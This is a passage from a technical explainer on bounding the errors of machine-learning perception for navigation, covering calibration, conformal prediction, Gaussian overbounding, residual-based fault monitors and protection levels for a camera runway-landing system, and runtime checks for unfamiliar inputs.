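The first part is the average noise that the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement. If five networks estimate 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 m, each with a spread of 1 m, the combined variance is 1 + 2 = 3 m² and the combined spread is 1.7 m. In a test with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that combining networks helped most on inputs far from the training data, where the networks tended to disagree.

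Networks trained on the same data can also give similar wrong answers, which makes the second part of the formula close to zero. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested an ensemble of five networks on forest measurements. Training on negative log-likelihood greatly improved the uncertainty estimates, but the standard deviation of the errors was still 1.76 times the predicted value. If those errors were normally distributed, an interval meant to contain 95 per cent of true values would contain about 73 per cent.

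### Measuring calibration and sharpness

To check calibration, an engineer runs the model on cases with known answers and finds where each true value falls in the predicted distribution. If the model is calibrated, 10 per cent of true values fall below the predicted 10th percentile, half fall below the 50th, and so on:

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1,

where Y is the true value and F(Y) is the probability that the model gave to values no larger than Y. *CRUDE* (2020) condenses the result into one score, the root mean square of the gaps between the expected and observed percentages. Suppose that 16, 50 and 84 per cent of true values fall below the predicted 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The gaps are 6, 0 and 6 points, which gives a score of 4.9 points, and the pattern shows that the predicted spread is too narrow.

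Sharpness describes how narrow the predicted distributions are. A common measure is the square root of the average predicted variance, and among equally well-calibrated models, lower is better. A model that predicted the same wide range of distances for every car could be calibrated but useless for driving. Narrow intervals can also be misleading. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) compared three models that predict the temperature at which a material loses its magnetism, and the one with the narrowest intervals was poorly calibrated.

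### From 95 per cent to one in a million

The simplest protection level is the predicted spread multiplied by a factor from the normal distribution, which is 1.96 for a risk of 5 per cent and 4.89 for a risk of one in a million. Suppose the distance model predicts a spread of 1 m for every image. That is correct for 999 images in 1,000, but the true spread is 10 m for the other one, perhaps because the sun is in the lens. About 94.9 per cent of all errors fall within 1.96 m, so the model would appear well calibrated at 95 per cent in a test on 10,000 images. Yet errors beyond 4.89 m would occur about 630 times in a million instead of once.

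An engineer who looked at the largest errors in that test would expect to find about six over 4.89 m. If the difficult images were a hundred times rarer, the bound would still fail seven times as often as it should, but the test would probably show no sign of it.

Weather forecasters have the same problem with storms. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, define tail calibration using only outcomes above a high threshold. Outcomes must exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and the forecasts must also be calibrated for how far outcomes exceed it. The researchers tested three kinds of model on British wind speeds, from simple formulas to more flexible generative neural networks, and none was calibrated in the tail. Penalizing tail errors during training improved tail calibration but made the forecasts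 worse overall.

The result shows that a good overall calibration score cannot support a claim about the tail. However, it concerns high wind speeds, which are extreme outcomes, while a protection level concerns extreme errors, which can also occur on calm days.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the assumption of a normal distribution with a count of past errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the split version in four steps:

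1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Run it on the other part, which contains n calibration cases, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position k = ⌈(1 − a)(n + 1)⌉, where a is the permitted risk and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use that error as the bound for each new estimate.

Suppose the distance model has nine calibration cases, with errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.6 m. For a risk of 20 per cent, k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth-smallest error is 1.4 m. If the model estimates 50 m for a new image, the interval runs from 48.6 to 51.4 m.

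The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new case is of the same kind as the nine calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the eighth calibration error only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. This holds for any model, because a poor model's large calibration errors give it a wide bound.

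This version gives every image the same bound. Designers can instead divide each calibration error by the spread the model predicted for that image, and apply the procedure to the ratios. If the chosen ratio is 2.5, an image with a predicted spread of 0.4 m gets a bound of 1 m, and one with a spread of 2 m gets a bound of 5 m. The guarantee is the same, but the bounds are more useful if the predicted spread distinguishes easy images from difficult ones.

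### How many calibration cases a bound needs

With the same nine cases, a risk of 10 per cent gives k = 9 and a bound of 2.6 m. A risk of 5 per cent gives k = ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there is no tenth error, so the procedure returns an infinite bound, which is correct but useless.

A finite bound requires k to be no larger than n:

(1 − a)(n + 1) ≤ n, which is the same as n ≥ 1/a − 1.

| Permitted risk per case | Calibration cases needed |
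|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 19 |
| 1 per cent | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 |
| 1 in 5 million (the APV-I figure) | 4,999,999 |

The APV-I figure applies to a whole approach, so each calibration case in the last row would have to be an approach too.

With the minimum number of cases, the bound is simply the largest error in the calibration set. The guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, and they have just one. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the formula for how the true risk varies from set to set. With 99,999 cases and a target of 1 in 100,000, the true risk has a 37 per cent chance of being above the target and a 5 per cent chance of being more than three times the target.

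Pasche and colleagues also offer a way to manage with fewer cases. They fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 5 per cent of calibration errors and extend it beyond the data. If S is the error and u the threshold where the fit begins, then

P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) × [1 + ξ(y − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ),

where σ now sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. To allow for uncertainty in the fit, they use the upper end of a confidence interval as the bound.

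The result depends heavily on ξ. Suppose that 5 per cent of errors exceed 2 m and the scale is 0.5 m. The bound that 1 in 100,000 errors exceed is then 6.3 m if ξ is close to 0, 8.7 m if it is 0.1 and 13.2 m if it is 0.2. A calibration set of 1,000 cases would have only about 50 errors above 2 m, which is too few to distinguish these values of ξ reliably.

In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases, the most cautious version of the method usually met its target at risks down to 1 in 100,000. But with 1,000 cases and the smallest risk, the calculation had numerical problems in up to 85 per cent of runs. With a realistic neural network, the method fell slightly short of its target at the smallest risk, even with 10,000 cases.

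Pasche and colleagues then forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern a day ahead, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite bounds. The new method gave usable ones, and the flow exceeded them no more often than the target rate. But that rate amounts to only 1.4 exceedances in 38 years. If the true risk had been twice the target, there would still have been almost a one in four chance of seeing no more than one exceedance.

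### Rare groups, sequences and changed conditions

The conformal guarantee holds on average across inputs. If 4 per cent of a car's images come from unlit roads, and the bound fails on all of those and on 1 per cent of the rest, its overall failure rate is just under 5 per cent. The bound therefore meets a 5 per cent target despite failing on every image from an unlit road. No method can guarantee the target for every possible input without further assumptions.

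Designers can calibrate each group separately, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues call Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group then needs its own 99,999 cases for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but rare groups have few cases. Pasche and colleagues reduce the number needed by extending the tail, but the result then depends on the fitted curve. Designers also have to define the groups in advance.

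The ranking argument assumes exchangeable data, meaning that the probabilities would stay the same if the calibration cases and the new case were shuffled. Successive video images break this assumption. At 30 images a second, 22 approaches of 150 seconds contain about 99,000 images, but they cover only 22 approaches. If glare affects one approach in 100, the calibration set may well contain no glare.

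When conditions differ between calibration and use, a weighted version gives more weight to the calibration cases most like the new one. The Aare carries more water in late spring and summer, so Pasche and colleagues gave the most weight to days from the same part of the year. They judged that the remaining dependence between successive days was probably too weak and short-lived to matter much.

The weighting needs a known pattern, such as the seasons. All data after 1999 were excluded because the river's behaviour had changed substantially. Weighting doesn't remove the sample-size limit either. In the standard weighted method, each calibration case has a weight between 0 and 1, and the bound is finite only if the weights add up to at least 1/a − 1. Cases that barely resemble the new one add almost nothing to that total.

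Online methods, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover, can widen the bound after a failure and narrow it slightly after each success. They need the true answer soon after each prediction. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the failure that would widen the bound may also take a very long time to occur.

### Overbounding in satellite navigation

Navigation engineers rely on a different method, overbounding. They replace the measured distribution of errors with a simpler one that is deliberately pessimistic, usually a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a larger spread. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, give the basic condition:

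F_ob(x) ≥ F_e(x) wherever F_e(x) ≤ ½, and F_ob(x) ≤ F_e(x) elsewhere,

where F_e(x) is the probability that the real error is below x, and F_ob(x) is the same probability under the overbound. In other words, the overbound gives at least as much probability as the real distribution to errors beyond any given size, in both directions. Engineers choose the smallest spread that achieves this.

A Gaussian overbound needs only one or two numbers, so a satellite with little spare capacity can broadcast it. It also survives addition. A position error is a weighted sum of the errors in the distances to several satellites. If those errors are independent, and each has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, overbounds on the separate errors combine into an overbound on the position error. The receiver can then compute a protection level for normal errors as

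PL = K √(Σ sᵢ² σᵢ²),

where σᵢ is the overbound's spread for satellite i, sᵢ is the effect of that satellite's error on the position, and K depends on the permitted risk. Real errors are often lopsided or biased, so engineers also use pairs of Gaussians, one shifted to each side. Faults need a separate calculation.

Large errors are more common in satellite navigation than a Gaussian fitted to ordinary errors would predict. A Gaussian overbound therefore needs a large spread, which makes it far too wide for ordinary errors. Li and colleagues combined a Gaussian for the tails with a more sharply peaked Cauchy distribution for the centre. This reduced the average vertical protection level by 15 per cent on simulated symmetric errors. On real, lopsided errors, the reduction was 21 per cent against one established method and 47 per cent against another. A crude bound can greatly reduce availability,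 because the receiver withdraws its position whenever the protection level exceeds the alert limit.

### Overbounding a model's errors

A Gaussian overbound would be too conservative for the distance model with one difficult image in 1,000. Any Gaussian with a spread below 10 m underestimates the probability of very large errors, so the overbound's spread must be 10 m for every image. For a risk of one in a million, the protection level is then 49 m, whereas an exact bound would be about 33 m, and 95 per cent of errors are within about 2 m. If the alert limit were 35 m, the Gaussian overbound would never allow the operation, even though an exact bound would.

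If a model recognised every difficult image and predicted a spread of 10 m for it, engineers could overbound the ratio of the error to the predicted spread, and the protection level for ordinary images would fall to 4.9 m. But if the model failed to recognise one difficult image in ten, the strict Gaussian overbound would again require 49 m for ordinary images. A useful protection level therefore depends on how well the predicted spread identifies the model's rare bad cases.

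Camera errors make it difficult to bound a model's error. Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022), in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, explain that the error in locating a corner in an image depends on the light around it, so a corner in shadow and one near a lamp need different error distributions. Many of the measurements in an image are often biased, sometimes more than half, and repeating the detection barely changes the bias. The errors from several points or images therefore may not average out, and a formula that assumes they are independent can give a protection level that is too small. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues knew of no tools that could guarantee the integrity of positions from end-to-end learned models.

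An overbound for a learned model would need accurate reference measurements, enough data from each set of conditions to describe the tail of the error distribution, and an allowance for bias and for dependence between images. It would also apply to only one version of the model, so engineers would have to check it again after each retraining.

### Credibility and integrity

Yan and colleagues call an uncertainty report credible if the evidence and modelling behind it justify its claims. Integrity is a separate judgement about whether hazardous use without a warning is rare enough in a particular operation. A credible report may show that the risk is too high for the operation to continue.

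They illustrate the difference with three hypothetical scenarios. In one, the system described earlier keeps its integrity despite poor accuracy. Its reported uncertainty can also be credible because it grows with the errors.

In another scenario, the current error is small, but the system understates its uncertainty because it ignores a dependence between its sensors. Suppose a car averages two distance estimates, each with a spread of 1 m. If their errors are independent, the average has a spread of 0.71 m, and the one-in-a-million bound is 3.5 m. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the true spread is 0.95 m, and errors exceed that bound about 270 times in a million. A validation test can expose the mistake before any dangerous error occurs.

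In the remaining scenario, the error passes the alert limit and no warning arrives in time. This is hazardous misleading information, but one such event does not prove that the risk is above the requirement. A system that exactly met the APV-I figure would average two such events in ten million approaches. Engineers still have to investigate each one, because the cause could also be a fault they left out of the analysis, a dependence they overlooked, or a fault probability they set too low.

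## Checking a model's outputs against one another

A bound that relies on a model's predicted spread fails when the model predicts too small a spread for a difficult input. Satellite receivers have a further safeguard, RAIM, which tests whether spare measurements are consistent with a single position. A trained model can have the same safeguard if it produces several outputs that must be consistent with one another. Researchers at Stanford University and A³, an Airbus company in California, have designed such a check for a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position as it approaches a runway.

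### From runway corners to a position

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) divided the task between a neural network and a conventional solver. The network finds the four corners of the runway in each picture. The solver then uses the runway's surveyed coordinates and the camera's known properties to search for the pose, meaning the aircraft's position and orientation, from which the camera would see the corners in those places. The network therefore only has to learn what runway corners look like.

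For each corner, the network assigns each cell of a coarse grid over the image a probability of containing that corner. The estimated location is the average of the cell positions, weighted by these probabilities, and can be more precise than a single pixel. The network also predicts a horizontal and a vertical spread for each corner, which it learns by minimising the negative log-likelihood.

The solver looks for the pose that minimises

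Σ [(uᵢ − vᵢ) / σᵢ]²,

where uᵢ is a coordinate from the network, vᵢ is where that coordinate would be if the pose were correct, and σᵢ is the predicted spread. A corner with a large spread therefore has less influence on the result.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves two spare measurements. A GPS receiver with two spare measurements can identify a faulty satellite, but the camera system can only detect that some corner is misplaced. This is because one misplaced corner makes two coordinates wrong. If the solver leaves out any one corner, the other three fit some pose exactly, so the fit can't show which corner is misplaced.

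### Testing the disagreement

Even the best pose rarely reproduces the network's corners perfectly. The remaining differences are the residuals. The monitor divides each residual by its predicted spread, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root, which gives a single measure of disagreement, r. If the network's errors follow normal distributions with the predicted spreads, r² follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent normal errors. With two spare measurements, the probability that ordinary noise pushes r above a threshold τ is

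P(r > τ) = exp(−τ²/2).

The monitor rejects the picture if r is greater than τ. For a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 4.8.

This version of the test comes from *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 algorithm instead calculates the height of the chi-squared curve at r² and rejects the picture if the height is above a threshold. With two spare measurements, the curve is highest at zero, so this rule would reject the best fits and accept the worst. The text of the 2025 paper describes the test correctly, and the decision line in its algorithm appears to be a mistake.

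For a simpler case, suppose an aircraft averages the readings of three altimeters, each with a spread of 1 m. Three readings and one unknown also leave two spare measurements. If one altimeter reads 9 m too high, the average is 3 m too high, and the residuals are 6, −3 and −3 m. This gives r = 7.3, so the monitor raises an alarm. If all three read 9 m too high, the average is 9 m too high, but r is zero, so the monitor raises no alarm.

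The same can happen with runway corners. If the camera has shifted in its mounting, every corner moves across the picture in roughly the same way, and a slightly different pose explains the movement. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated and cannot detect a fault when the correlation is perfect. The solver can also introduce an error when the corners are correct. Zhu and colleagues warn that a solver may settle on a wrong pose whose residuals are almost as small as those of the right one.

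### The 2025 experiment

Valentin and colleagues trained three standard networks on 10,093 pictures and validated them on 1,261. The pictures came from the Landing Approach Runway Detection data set, which covers various runways, lighting conditions and approach angles, with the runway's four corners labelled in each picture. The mean error was 0.80 pixel for ResNet18, 0.65 for ResNet50 and 0.50 for EfficientNet B5. All three processed between 30 and 60 pictures a second on an ordinary laptop.

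The remaining tests used ResNet18. Its predicted spreads were close to the observed errors but slightly too small, and the researchers suggest widening them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. If the true spread is 1.2 times the predicted one, ordinary noise pushes r above 4.8 about once in 3,000 pictures instead of once in 100,000. If the predicted spreads are too large, errors must be larger before the monitor raises an alarm.

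In one picture, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. A runway that much shorter doesn't match the surveyed one from any pose, so the disagreement was large. When the same kind of mistake was simulated in every validation picture, the values of r for the altered cases were clearly separate from those for the ordinary ones.

This result supports using the method to detect large errors that distort the shape of the runway. It does not provide a missed detection rate for smaller errors, which could stay within the noise. The researchers cropped each picture around the runway, which a separate detector would have to do in flight, so the experiment left out cases where the detector picks a taxiway or the wrong runway. If the detector picked a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners could fit together perfectly and the check could miss the error.

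### From the test to a protection level

A picture that passes the test may still contain a fault, so Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate how far an undetected fault could move the estimated pose. They adapt a method from satellite navigation to compute this limit, called a protection level, separately for each direction and angle. Their example has four corners and sets both the integrity budget and the false alarm budget at 1 in 100,000.

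The calculation starts with a list of fault hypotheses. Each hypothesis states which corners are wrong but leaves open how far they are wrong and in which direction. Without such a list there would be no finite bound, because an arbitrary combination of errors could imitate any change of pose. If each corner is faulty with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that a particular set of s corners is faulty and the rest are sound is

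pˢ(1 − p)⁴⁻ˢ.

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that p, the probability that a given corner is faulty, is 1 in 10,000. The probability of exactly one faulty corner is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the probability of two or more is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The method cannot handle two faulty corners out of four, because the two sound corners provide only four coordinates for six unknowns. It therefore treats every case with two or more faulty corners as a failure and subtracts 6 × 10⁻⁸ from the budget.

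Half of what remains, 4.97 × 10⁻⁶, goes to ordinary noise and half to single faults. The researchers chose an equal split as a starting point because they had no measured fault statistics.

The allowance for noise is again the spread multiplied by a factor from the normal distribution. For a risk of 4.97 × 10⁻⁶, the allowance is 4.57σ, where σ is the spread of the estimated pose in the chosen direction.

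For faults, the monitor may miss a share equal to the budget divided by the probability of a fault:

4.97 × 10⁻⁶ / (4 × 10⁻⁴) = 1.2 per cent.

The next step is to find the most dangerous direction for a fault. Part of any fault looks like a change of pose and moves the estimate, and the rest appears in the residuals. The danger depends on the ratio between them:

g = (movement of the estimate) / (contribution to r).

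In the altimeter example, a 9 m fault in one altimeter moves the average by 3 m and contributes 7.3 to r, so g is 0.41 m. For the runway, an error in one corner can point in many directions, and g is different for each direction. A matrix formula gives the largest g for each corner without a search, and the calculation keeps the largest of the four.

The fault's size is still unknown. A larger fault moves the estimate further, but the monitor is also more likely to detect it. The calculation therefore solves for the size at which the monitor misses exactly 1.2 per cent of faults. Noise sometimes cancels part of a fault's contribution to r, so this size is well above the threshold. With a threshold of 4.8, the fault has to contribute about 7.0, which Beyer Bruvik and colleagues write as λ.

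The protection level is the sum of the two allowances:

PL = gλ + kσ,

with g at its largest value, λ = 7.0 and k = 4.57. If a fault contributes more than 7.0 to r, the monitor misses it in fewer than 1.2 per cent of cases. If it contributes less, it moves the estimate by less than gλ, and only unusually large noise can push the total error past the protection level. For the three altimeters, the same values give 0.41 × 7.0 + 4.57 × 0.58 = 5.5 m.

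| Quantity in the four-corner example | Value |
|---|---|
| Detection threshold, τ | 4.8 |
| Risk from two or more faulty corners | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Budget for noise, and the same again for single faults | 4.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Noise multiplier, k | 4.57 |
| Permitted missed detection | 1.2 per cent |
| Fault scale, λ | 7.0 |

The false alarm budget applies to each test, so with 4,500 pictures in an approach and independent noise, about 4 per cent of approaches would have at least one false alarm. A designer could test less often or require several failures in a row, but either would use up part of the time to alert.

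### The simulated bounds

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues applied the method to a simulated runway 50 m wide and 3 km long. They placed the camera 1 km from the near end at a height of 150 m and gave each coordinate independent noise of 1 pixel. With the runway's four corners, the protection level along the direction of flight was more than 400 m. With 20 points along the runway edges, it was about 32 m, and with 30 it was below 26 m.

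The distance to the runway is hard to measure from straight ahead, because moving forwards changes the picture in almost the same way as tilting the nose. On a normal 3-degree descent path, 2 km from the runway, the bound along the track was more than 700 m, while the sideways and vertical bounds were between 24 and 52 m. A system with the APV-I horizontal limit of 40 m would have to declare itself unavailable at that distance.

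The bounds shrink about tenfold if another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation. At 2 km they fall to less than 140 m along the track, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m in height. These figures treat the supplied orientation as exact. In the simulated camera, a tilt error of 0.1 degrees would move every corner by about 13 pixels, compared with the assumed noise of 1 pixel. A real system would therefore have to allow for that instrument's errors and faults.

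The protection level is proportional to the pixel noise, so widening the predicted spreads by 20 per cent, as the 2025 results suggest, would raise the protection level by 20 per cent. As the number of points n grows, the allowance for noise shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the allowance for faults shrinks faster, as n^(−3/4).

All these bounds rely on a linear approximation, which assumes that the estimated pose is close enough to the true one for the corners to move in proportion to changes in the pose. That assumption is hard to defend for a bound of 400 m at a distance of 1 km, but more plausible for the 26 m bound.

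### When no finite bound exists

The probability of two or more faulty corners grows roughly as 6p², because four corners form six pairs. At the assumed fault rate of 1 in 10,000, this uses less than 1 per cent of the integrity budget. The budget is gone when

6p² = 10⁻⁵, so p = 0.0013.

If each corner is faulty in more than about 0.13 per cent of pictures, the risk from double faults alone exceeds what is permitted. No protection level is large enough in that case, however precise the network is on ordinary pictures.

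Adding points does not always help. Thirty points form 435 pairs, so at the assumed fault rate, double faults use 43 per cent of the budget if the method covers only single faults. Five or more points make it possible to cover double faults too, leaving only triple and larger faults uncovered. The same arithmetic gives the highest fault rate for several designs:

| Points | Simultaneous faults covered | Highest fault rate per point |
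|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 per cent |
| 5 | 2 | 1.0 per cent |
| 30 | 1 | 0.015 per cent |
| 30 | 2 | 0.14 per cent |

Even a design below its limit has a finite bound only if the geometry allows one, and that bound may be too wide to use. For example, with five points and two faults, only three points are fault-free, which is barely enough to determine the pose.

The integrity budget in the example is also 50 times looser than the APV-I figure of 2 × 10⁻⁷, even if it covers a whole approach. With the stricter figure and four corners, λ rises to 8.3 and k to 5.4, so the bound grows by less than a fifth. But the highest permitted fault rate drops to 0.018 per cent, less than twice the rate assumed in the example.

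### An assumed fault rate

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues have no failure record for the network and leave measuring its fault rate to future work. The simulation therefore shows how large the bounds would be if the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 were true, but it cannot show that a real network meets the integrity requirement.

The assumption that corners fail independently may matter even more. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues give a misidentified runway edge as an example of a fault, which could affect the corners at both ends of the edge. The 184 m error in the 2025 experiment moved both far corners together. The monitor detected this error because the runway's apparent length changed, but the four-corner protection level doesn't cover it. Other movements of the same two corners could match a change of pose exactly and leave no residual.

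At the assumed rate, a fault affects about 4 pictures in 10,000. If one in 40 of those faults involved two corners, double faults alone would reach the limit of 1 in 100,000. The method can include known correlations in ordinary noise, but this does not address faults that occur together.

Other designers of camera navigation also have to assume a fault rate. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, describes a system that can continue an approach with a camera, inertial sensors and a barometric altimeter after satellite navigation fails. Its designers took a suggested rate of 1 camera fault in 10,000 approaches and raised it to 1.6 in 10,000 as a precaution. They assign 4 × 10⁻⁸ of their total risk budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach to ordinary noise, which leaves 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for faults. (The article prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, apparently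 by mistake.) The monitor may therefore miss at most 1 fault in 1,000. If faults were ten times as common, it could miss only 1 in 10,000.

Thys and colleagues say the true rate is hard to determine because aviation lacks decades of experience with this kind of camera. They also list selecting a landmark on the wrong runway among the faults a monitor has to handle.

### Removing a bad measurement

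With more than four points, a system can try to discard a faulty point and continue, but it may discard the wrong one. Schön (2020), in *Integrity*, includes this in the formula for integrity risk:

IR = P(fault) × [P(missed) + P(detected) × P(wrong measurement removed | detected)].

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 approach in 10,000, and the monitor misses 1 fault in 1,000. Missed faults then contribute a risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach. If the system removes the wrong measurement after 1 detection in 100, that contributes another 10⁻⁶, ten times as much. A monitor that only raises an alarm avoids the second risk but makes the system available less often.

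The usual rule is to keep the measurements that agree and remove those that do not. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which 60 per cent of the measurements have the same large bias, so the rule removes the correct 40 per cent and makes the result worse. Satellite receivers can generally assume that most satellites are working correctly, but this assumption is less safe for points that come from one picture and one network.

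### Learned protection levels for city driving

*Data-driven protection levels for camera and 3D map-based safe urban localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) describes an earlier approach that uses neural networks to estimate the whole distribution of the position error. It is designed for cars in streets where buildings block or reflect satellite signals. The car has a rough estimate of its position and a three-dimensional map made with laser scanners. A program uses the map to work out what the surroundings should look like from the estimated position. One network compares this view with the camera picture and predicts the position error, and another predicts the spread of that error.

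Gupta and Gao repeated the comparison from 24 positions, chosen at random within 1 m of the estimate in each direction, instead of relying on a single prediction. Each position's distance from the original estimate is known in each direction, so the method can convert all 24 results into predictions of the same error. If the network is working well, the predictions agree. The method gives less weight to outliers, combines the predictions into one distribution and calculates the protection level from its tails.

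The researchers trained the networks on pictures from six drives around Karlsruhe, Germany, and tested them on a seventh. For an integrity risk of 1 in 100, the true error exceeded the sideways and lengthways protection levels about 1 per cent of the time, as required. When they used only the network's predicted spread, without the 24 comparisons, the failure rate rose to 5 per cent.

The bounds were still too wide for regular use. The false alarm rate, by a measure that weights false alarms among all alarms raised, was 0.47 sideways with an alert limit of 0.85 m, and 0.40 lengthways with a limit of 1.50 m. When Gupta and Gao asked for a risk below 1 in 100, either the failure rate did not fall to match or the bounds and false alarms grew considerably. They suggest that their uncertainty estimate may be inaccurate for rarer errors. The starting positions in the test were also artificial,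 made by shifting the true positions at random, as in training.

The later runway method gives the network a smaller task and computes the rest with geometry. It also has an explicit list of faults and a risk budget 1,000 times smaller than Gupta and Gao's. However, its protection levels come from a simulation with an assumed fault rate, while Gupta and Gao measured how often their bounds failed on real pictures. The smaller budget is therefore a stricter target that the runway method has yet to meet with real data, and it doesn't show that the method performs better.

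Both approaches are vulnerable to errors that affect most of the evidence at once. All 24 comparisons use the same map, so if a new building is missing from it, their agreement proves little. The method would then give less weight to any comparison that happened to be right.

Schön pointed out in 2020 that there were far too few observations to estimate the integrity risk of satellite positioning for city driving in general. Research on city streets continues with other sensors. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026), for example, concerns satellite and inertial measurements.

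### Do separately trained models fail independently?

A designer can also compare whole models. Two separately trained networks could each estimate the aircraft's pose, and the system could raise an alarm if they disagree. If each network were wrong on 1 picture in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would be wrong on 1 in a million.

Separate training does not guarantee this, because some pictures are harder than others. Let q be the probability that a network trained in this way is wrong on a particular picture, and let p be the average of q over all pictures. Even if chance differences in training affect the two networks independently,

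P(both wrong) = average of q² = p² + variance of q.

The result equals p² only if every picture is equally difficult. Suppose that all the errors come from the 1 per cent of pictures with strong glare, and each network is wrong on a tenth of those. Each is still wrong on 1 picture in 1,000 overall, but both are wrong on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence would suggest. A third network and a majority vote don't solve the problem:

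| Wrong results per million pictures | All pictures equally difficult | Errors only in glare |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both of two networks | 1 | 100 |
| At least two of three networks | 3 | 280 |

Integrity depends on how often both networks are wrong at once and their answers are close enough to agree, because the comparison cannot detect those errors. If one network puts the aircraft 50 m too far left and the other 50 m too far right, the system raises an alarm. Two classifiers that choose between only two categories, however, always agree when both are wrong. Networks that estimate a position may also make the same error for the same reason, such as mistaking a taxiway crossing for the end of the runway.

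Using different algorithms can reduce the overlap in failures. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2010 lane monitor by Mario and Rife that finds the lane with two vision algorithms and raises an alarm when a measure of their agreement passes a set threshold. But if both algorithms use the same camera, a dirty lens can still make both fail. Extra cameras protect against that, and Thys and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat hardware failures in optical sensors as independent. Fog on the approach, however, affects every visible-light camera on the aircraft, so Thys and colleagues count the surroundings as a separate source of errors.

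A sensor that works on a different principle removes more of the shared causes of error. For example, glare does not affect a barometric altimeter, so the altimeter can expose a wrong height from the camera. But it cannot detect a sideways error, and it adds faults of its own. Thys and colleagues warn that adding a camera to a satellite navigation system can tighten the integrity requirement on the satellites, because the same total budget then has to cover the camera's faults too. They avoid this by calculating one position without the camera and another without the satellites.

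Engineers can measure how often two models are wrong on the same case by running one of them on the cases that the other got wrong. If the first model is wrong on 1 picture in 1,000, a million labelled pictures provide about 1,000 such cases. If the second model is right on all of them, and the cases are independent, its failure rate on such pictures is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The probability that both are wrong is then at most about 3 in a million, for pictures like those in the test. If the 1,000 cases came from a few sunny afternoons, there would effectively be far fewer independent cases, and the upper limit would be much higher.

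## Recognising inputs the model cannot handle

Comparing several outputs cannot expose an error that they all share. A monitor can also examine the input, or the model's internal values as it processes that input. Either check may show that a picture is unsuitable even when the outputs computed from it all agree.

### Three questions for a monitor

Take a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. A monitor could check whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain, for example in daylight and on a normal descent path. It could check whether the picture resembles the training pictures, or look for signs that the model's answer to this picture is wrong. Researchers in different fields developed these checks separately and often used the same names for different things. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical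 Machine Learning*, sort them as follows:

| Question | Name | What the monitor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Are we within the stated conditions? | Operational design domain monitoring | Position, weather and similar data, compared with written rules |
| Does the input resemble the training data? | Out-of-distribution detection | The input's statistics or content |
| Is this output likely to be wrong? | Out-of-model-scope detection | The model's internal values and outputs |

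Three questions about an input can have different answers: whether the written conditions permit it, whether the training set covers it, and whether the model handles it correctly. For example, the conditions may permit landings on snow-covered runways although the training set contains none, and the model may still find such a runway correctly.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs that it handles correctly:

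D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the right one. A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. No monitor can do this by calculation, because it would need the right answer. The scope also belongs to one particular network, so a monitor that suits one version may not suit the next.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides monitoring into the input, the output and the situation representation (the model's internal description of the scene). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) states that existing methods cover the input and the output but not the internal description. It proposes rejecting a picture if the network's internal values lack the features that its position estimate relies on. Such a picture might look ordinary and still produce a confident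 position estimate.

### How three detectors work

Before a neural network computes an answer, it turns the picture into a list of internal numbers called features. A distance detector uses them in four steps:

1. Engineers run the network on the training pictures and record the features.
2. They calculate the mean μ and the spread s of each feature.
3. In use, the detector measures how far a new picture's features x are from the means, d = √Σ[(xᵢ − μᵢ)/sᵢ]².
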